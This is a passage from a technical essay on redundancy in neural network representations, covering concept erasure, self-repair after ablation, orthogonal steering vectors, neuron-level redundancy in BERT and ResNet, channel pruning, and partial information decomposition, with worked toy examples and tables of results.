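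The low completeness of INLP and R-LACE doesn't necessarily mean that a lot of information survived. A removal counts as complete only if the probe gives "singular" and "plural" a 50% probability each. INLP's score of 0.33 means the probe still gave one of them about 83% on average, but the score doesn't depend on whether the probe was right. Canby and colleagues trained these probes only on unedited activations, and they note that no English sentence has a subject without a number. An ablated activation may therefore be unlike any in the probe's training data, so the probe could give the wrong number a high probability.

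The rest of the network also learned only from unedited activations, so it has the same difficulty. A probe trained before the edit is therefore a better guide to the network's response than one trained afterward, but a worse guide to what information remains. Interventions with higher reliability generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. AlterRep lowered BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero, so it nearly always chose the wrong form, whereas a perfect removal should only have left it guessing.

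### Later layers can rebuild what an ablation removes

When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. BERT had recovered most of the removed information. It recovered less after removal from a layer in the second half of the network, and the probes lost 17 to 46 points.

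Nonlinear layers can do this without duplicate linear copies. In the earlier example, where the label is the product of two signs, a layer that multiplies the signs lets any probe read the label, even though no linear probe could predict it before. BERT can also bring in information from other words in the sentence. This seems to be harder when BERT can't see the word it has to predict. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from the second layer in that setting, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy.

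*LEACE* therefore proposes *concept scrubbing*, which erases a concept at every layer. It erases the concept at the first layer, runs the next layer on the result, and computes the next erasure from these new activations. Computing every erasure from the unedited network could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. INLP is unsuitable because it removes so many dimensions that applying it at every layer would reduce the output to gibberish.

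The next table shows how well language models predicted text after scrubbing removed part-of-speech information. Scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token (a word or part of a word).

| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
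| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. The result for Pythia 12B suggests a more cautious reading, because after scrubbing the model did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing the ability to tell nouns from verbs should not make a model worse than that, so the erasures must also have disrupted other processing.

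### Self-repair

Other components can also compensate for an ablated one, which is called *self-repair*. We can detect it by comparing the ablation's total and direct effects. The *total effect* is the change in output when the rest of the network can respond to the ablation. The *direct effect* is the change in output when we hold all later components at the values they had in a normal run.

Suppose component A adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, and component B adds 1 only if A is missing. Ablating A leaves the score at 1, so the total effect is zero. If we also hold B at its usual value of 0, the score falls to 0, so the direct effect is 1. Now suppose instead that A and B both always contribute 1, and the score is the larger of the two contributions. Ablating A then changes nothing, even if we hold B fixed. An ablation can therefore leave the score unchanged either because a backup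 switches on or because a duplicate was already active.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison by ablating layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,208 factual prompts. Direct effects were usually larger than total effects. For the layer with the clearest pattern, later layers made up for about 69% of the direct effect. The paper found this self-repair in models trained without *dropout*, a method that might be expected to produce it because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

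Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across many model families and sizes, even when they ablated only one attention head, a component that moves information between words. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind this repair. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation before the network computes its output. If an ablation shrinks the activation, this step enlarges what remains. That may account for about 30% of the repair. The other is a small set of neurons that normally weaken the head's contribution and do so less when the head is gone.

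Self-repair is more common in some networks than in others. In four models that make predictions from tables of data, the same comparison found that between 16% and 78% of layer ablations were redundant, meaning neither effect was present, but at most 11% were repaired. These experiments also removed whole layers or heads, so it is less clear how strongly a network repairs the loss of a single direction, although the final rescaling would apply there too.

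### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

High-correlation redundancy means that many orthogonal directions each predict a label. Its causal counterpart would be many orthogonal vectors that each cause the same behaviour when we add them to a network's activations. Vectors used this way are called *steering vectors*.

In 2024, a researcher reported finding more than 800 orthogonal steering vectors that made a language model write code when added at layer 8. The researcher started with one vector that worked, then looked for others that were orthogonal to all the earlier ones but produced similar activations at layer 16. The vectors' effects at layer 16 were nearly parallel, unlike those of random vectors. The last vectors found had effects less similar to the first vector's and did not always produce code.

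Several replies suggested that the vectors might all work through one shared direction. We can check this with the limit we used for Roger's twenty probes. If 800 orthogonal vectors are equally aligned with a direction d, their cosines with it can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. These vectors had length 20, so each could have a component of up to 0.71 along d. The original vector had length 7 and would need a cosine of only about 0.1 to match that. One commenter made a similar calculation, got cosines of 0.05 and 0.15, and found these plausible for a steering vector.

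Another proposed testing whether the effect is proportional to the change in activations. If it is, any smooth measure of how strongly the model tends to write code must have a shared direction, which is the gradient of that measure. A steering vector can affect the measure only through its component along this gradient.

Averaging the vectors gives a further test. A commenter argued that we shouldn't expect the average of many of them to work, because it is too short. The average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 4.5, and a single vector fails when scaled down to 7. But scaling a vector down also shrinks its component along d, from 0.71 to 0.25, whereas averaging leaves that component at 0.71. If the shared direction were the whole explanation, the average should work despite its length, and deleting the component along d from every vector should make all 800 fail, just as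 ablating the mean difference made all twenty truth probes fail.

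## How do definitions based on neurons or shared information differ?

Roger's and Mennen's definitions consider every direction in activation space. Other researchers use the word "redundancy" for a fixed list of parts, usually a network's neurons, and ask which parts the network could do without or what information several parts share. Their answers can differ from Roger's and Mennen's on the same data.

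We can compare the definitions on three of the earlier examples, each with two coordinates. In the *copied* dataset, both coordinates equal the label. In the *noise-cancelling* dataset, coordinate 2 only measures noise in coordinate 1. In the *exclusive-or* dataset, the label is the product of two signs, so it depends only on whether they differ.

### Correlated and irrelevant neurons

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied BERT and a similar language model, XLNet, each with 9,984 neurons across 13 layers. They computed the correlation between every pair of neurons on about 44,000 words and grouped neurons with strong positive or negative correlations. They kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on those. They could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's this way without lowering average accuracy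 on eleven language tasks.

The dropped neurons weren't necessarily close copies of the ones they kept. At the threshold used for these figures, two groups could merge if their neurons had an average correlation of only 0.3, meaning one neuron explains about 9% of another's variance. BERT still had about 1,500 neurons left, and that number alone may have been enough for the tasks. To find out whether the grouping mattered, we would have to compare these neurons with 1,500 chosen at random.

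Two correlated coordinates can also both be needed to predict a label. The two noise-cancelling coordinates have a correlation of 0.64, so this method could group them and keep only one. Accuracy would then fall from 98.9% to 84.1% or 50%, depending on which one it kept.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by their usefulness for each task and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the full performance. In BERT, they needed 290 neurons to identify parts of speech, 750 to divide sentences into phrases, and only 10 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They called the remaining neurons redundant for the task, explicitly including irrelevant ones, so a neuron can be redundant even if nothing else in the network repeats its information. The 10-neuron result comes from a version of BERT that they had already trained on the question task,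 and that training may have concentrated the answer in a few neurons.

### Random subsets of neurons

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) chose neurons at random. They say a layer has *diffused redundancy* if most random subsets above a certain size perform about as well as the whole layer. Their main example is ResNet50, an image classifier with 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe trained on a random 20% of these neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all of them.

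Their measure of diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − f/d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer. To find f, we choose a tolerance δ and look for the smallest number of neurons at which random subsets reach, on average, a share δ of the full layer's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues estimated each average from five random subsets. The table gives DR for δ = 0.9, which is the share of neurons they could discard while keeping 90% of the accuracy.

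| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The same ResNet50 layer could lose 90% of its neurons on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on Flowers, so DR depends on the task as well as the layer. It also depends on the layer's width, since a ResNet50 trained with only 8 neurons in this layer needed almost all of them. Dropping neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, which average accuracy doesn't show.

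Random subsets work partly because they nearly always overlap the mean-difference direction. This direction is a unit vector with one entry per neuron, so its squared entries add up to 1. A random fifth of the neurons contains a fifth of that total on average, which leaves the class means about 45% (√0.2) as far apart as before. A subset is likely to miss the direction completely only if the direction involves very few neurons. If it involves one neuron, a random fifth misses it 80% of the time. With ten neurons this falls to 11%, and with fifty to about 1 in 70,000.

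As with Roger's twenty directions, this is enough only if the scatter within each class is small. If the neurons have independent noise and share the difference evenly, using a fifth of them instead of the whole layer lowers accuracy from over 99.9% to 98.7% when the within-class standard deviation is 10% of the full distance, and from 99.4% to 87% when it is 20%.

A layer with diffused redundancy at 20% also has high-correlation redundancy. If we divide its neurons at random into five equal parts and train a probe on each part, each probe would do nearly as well as a probe on the full layer. The probes' weights would be orthogonal because no two probes use the same neurons.

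Diffused redundancy doesn't protect information from a well-chosen ablation. Dropping 80% of ResNet50's neurons removes about 1,640 dimensions but does little harm to performance on CIFAR-10. Making the ten class means equal removes at most nine dimensions, yet it leaves no linearly available class information in any subset of neurons, because the means then match in every coordinate.

### Rotating the axes

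Rotating the activations preserves lengths and angles, so each direction maps to one along which the activations have the same values, and orthogonal directions stay orthogonal. High-correlation redundancy and ablation redundancy therefore stay the same. Redundancy defined in terms of neurons can change completely, because the rotation mixes the neurons.

If a representation consists of ten identical copies of a ±1 label, any one coordinate classifies perfectly, so DR is 0.9. We can rotate the data so that the mean-difference direction becomes the first axis. The first coordinate is then √10 or −√10, and the other nine are always zero. A random subset now helps only if it includes the first coordinate, so we need eight of the ten coordinates to reach an average accuracy of 90%. DR falls to 0.2, although the rotation doesn't change the distances between the points.

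Nanda and colleagues ran a similar experiment, comparing random neurons with random projections of the layer onto the same number of dimensions. A random projection is equivalent to choosing neurons after a random rotation, apart from a change of coordinates that a fully trained linear probe can undo. The random neurons did significantly better. Overlap with the mean-difference direction can't explain this, because random neurons and random projections keep the same share of the squared distance between the means on average. The advantage must come from how activations scatter around the means, or from how well training finds the best probe.

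### Can other neurons take over?

A channel in an image network is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Engineers *prune* a network by removing channels it can do without. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, argue that two properties of a channel matter for pruning. Its *relevance* is how much it reveals about the target, which they measured by its correlation with the network's margin in favour of the correct class. Its *replaceability* is how well other channels in the same layer can perform its function.

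They removed 2,720 channels one at a time from three networks trained on CIFAR-100, without retraining, then replaced each channel with a linear reconstruction from eight others in the same layer. Among removals that had noticeably increased the loss, the reconstruction reduced the loss in 84.3% of cases and repaired a median of 68.7% of the damage. The amount of damage repaired had a correlation of 0.42 with reconstruction quality and 0.23 with relevance. Among channels of similar relevance, the correlation with reconstruction quality was 0.22.

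Next, they pruned many channels at once and briefly retrained the networks. The table shows how much accuracy remained for the best method of each kind, averaged over different amounts of pruning. "Local" methods use a channel's overlap with others in its layer, how strongly it responds to its input, or both. "Target" methods use relevance and information shared about the target.

| | Best local method | Best target method | Size of the weights |
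|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.454 |
| VGG-16 | 0.611 | 0.543 | 0.706 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.564 | 0.464 | 0.420 |

Local methods beat target methods in all three networks, but in VGG-16, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked even better. This comparison tests replaceability less directly than the single removals do, because local methods can also use the strength of a channel's response. Safaai and colleagues caution that their strongest evidence comes from one dataset and one type of network.

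Our small datasets show that relevance and replaceability do not always go together. Each copied coordinate is perfectly relevant and perfectly replaceable. In the exclusive-or dataset, neither coordinate alone carries any information about the label and neither can be reconstructed from the other, yet both are needed to predict it. In the noise-cancelling dataset, each coordinate explains 40.5% of the other's variance, but all of that explained variance is noise. A good reconstruction therefore need not contain any information about the label.

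### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. A label with two equally likely values has one bit of uncertainty, so a perfect predictor provides one bit and a useless one provides none. Unlike R², mutual information includes information that only a nonlinear decoder could use.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced *partial information decomposition* to split the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, provide about a target Y. *Redundant* information R is available from either source, *unique* information U₁ or U₂ from only one of them, and *synergistic* information S only from both together. These parts have to satisfy

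I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

where I(X₁; Y) is the mutual information between X₁ and Y.

If both sources are copies of a one-bit label, each source alone provides one bit about the label, and the two together also provide one bit. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero. The second equation then gives R = 1 bit of redundant information.

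If the label is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, neither bit alone provides any information about it, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. Together the bits determine the label, so the synergy S is 1 bit.

In the noise-cancelling dataset, coordinate 1 alone provides 0.49 bits, coordinate 2 alone provides none, and the two together provide 0.96. The redundancy R and the unique information U₂ are therefore zero, the unique information U₁ is 0.49, and the synergy S is 0.47. A linear probe can gain the synergistic information by using coordinate 2 to cancel the noise in coordinate 1, so synergy does not always require a nonlinear probe, as it does in the exclusive-or dataset.

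The decomposition also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the exclusive-or dataset by 45 degrees, its diagonals become the axes. Either coordinate alone then determines the label, so the synergistic bit becomes a redundant bit. Rotating the two copies by 45 degrees puts the whole label in one coordinate and leaves the other at zero, so their redundant bit becomes a unique bit.

### The dispute over measuring redundancy

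The three equations have four unknowns, and our examples were easy only because many of the terms were zero. In general, the equations determine the difference between S and R but not their individual values, so we also need a definition of redundant information.

Williams and Beer proposed measuring redundancy by finding the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each possible value of the target, then averaging these amounts. Suppose the target is a pair of independent random bits, with the first bit as one source and the second as the other. Whatever the target's value, each source narrows it down from four possibilities to two, which provides one bit of information. The redundancy is therefore one bit, even though the sources have nothing in common and each reveals a different half of the target.

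Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, trace the debate that followed. Harder and colleagues objected that this measure compares the amount of information in each source, not its content. They proposed an *identity* rule, under which the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is just a copy of them. For two independent bits, the redundancy should therefore be zero. Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches to the decomposition, without reaching a consensus.

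*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no decomposition can obey both the original rules and the identity rule while keeping all its parts non-negative. The conflict appears when the three sources are two independent bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three together. This target contains two bits of information because any two sources determine the third.

1. Any two of the sources are independent, so by the identity rule they share nothing about the target.
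2. Any one source can be computed from the other two, so by the same rule it shares one bit with that pair.
3. There are three ways to match one source with the other two, and each requires a separate part of one bit.
4. The three parts add up to three bits, but the target contains only two.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that a weaker rule, that independent sources share no information about a copy of themselves, is enough for a contradiction. It also points out that the 2014 proof relied on the unstated assumption that renaming the target's values makes no difference.

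A popular simple measure sets R to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Liardi and colleagues note that several other measures agree with it when two sources and a single target are jointly Gaussian. But it can't distinguish copies from separate contributions. With Gaussian data, R is half a bit for two noisy copies that each explain half the target's variance, and it is also half a bit for two independent, equally variable sources whose sum is the target.

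### Information decomposition in neural networks

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied a version of the decomposition to language models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded as a model generated 100 tokens, then measured the information that pairs of heads carried about their own future activity. Redundancy dominated in the early and late layers, and synergy in the middle ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of a model's heads lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to redundant heads lowered it least.

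These results concern the information heads carry about each other's activity, so they don't show whether a concept such as gender has a redundant representation. The measurements also reduce each head's output to its length, which discards its direction. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that the study covers only pairs of heads, so it misses synergy that requires three or more. They note that the full decomposition is intractable with six or more sources, while a single layer can have thousands of neurons.

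Safaai and colleagues tested whether redundant information about a target identifies replaceable channels, using a more elaborate measure that does not assume Gaussian data. Redundant information correlated strongly with relevance, at 0.81 to 0.88 depending on the network. Its correlation with a channel's overlap with others in its layer was about −0.2 in the two networks for which they report it.

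### The same examples under each definition

The copied coordinates are redundant under every definition in the next table except ablation redundancy. The exclusive-or has no redundancy under any of them. The noise-cancelling coordinates look partly redundant if we compare them with each other, but not if we ask what each reveals about the label. With only two coordinates, DR can't exceed 0.5.

| Definition | Copied coordinates | Noise-cancelling coordinates | Exclusive-or |
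|---|---|---|---|
| High-correlation redundancy | Yes; each coordinate classifies perfectly | No; the best probe reaches 98.9%, but no two orthogonal directions both exceed 76% | No; there is no linearly available information |
| Ablation redundancy | No; ablating (1, 1)/√2 removes the label | No; ablating coordinate 1 removes the label | No; ablating either coordinate defeats even nonlinear probes |
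| Correlation between neurons | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Diffused redundancy (DR, with δ = 0.9) | 0.5 | 0 | 0, using a nonlinear probe |
| Replaceability (share of each coordinate's variance that the other explains) | 100% | 40.5% | 0% |
| Partial information decomposition | 1 redundant bit | 0.49 unique bits and 0.47 synergistic bits | 1 synergistic bit |
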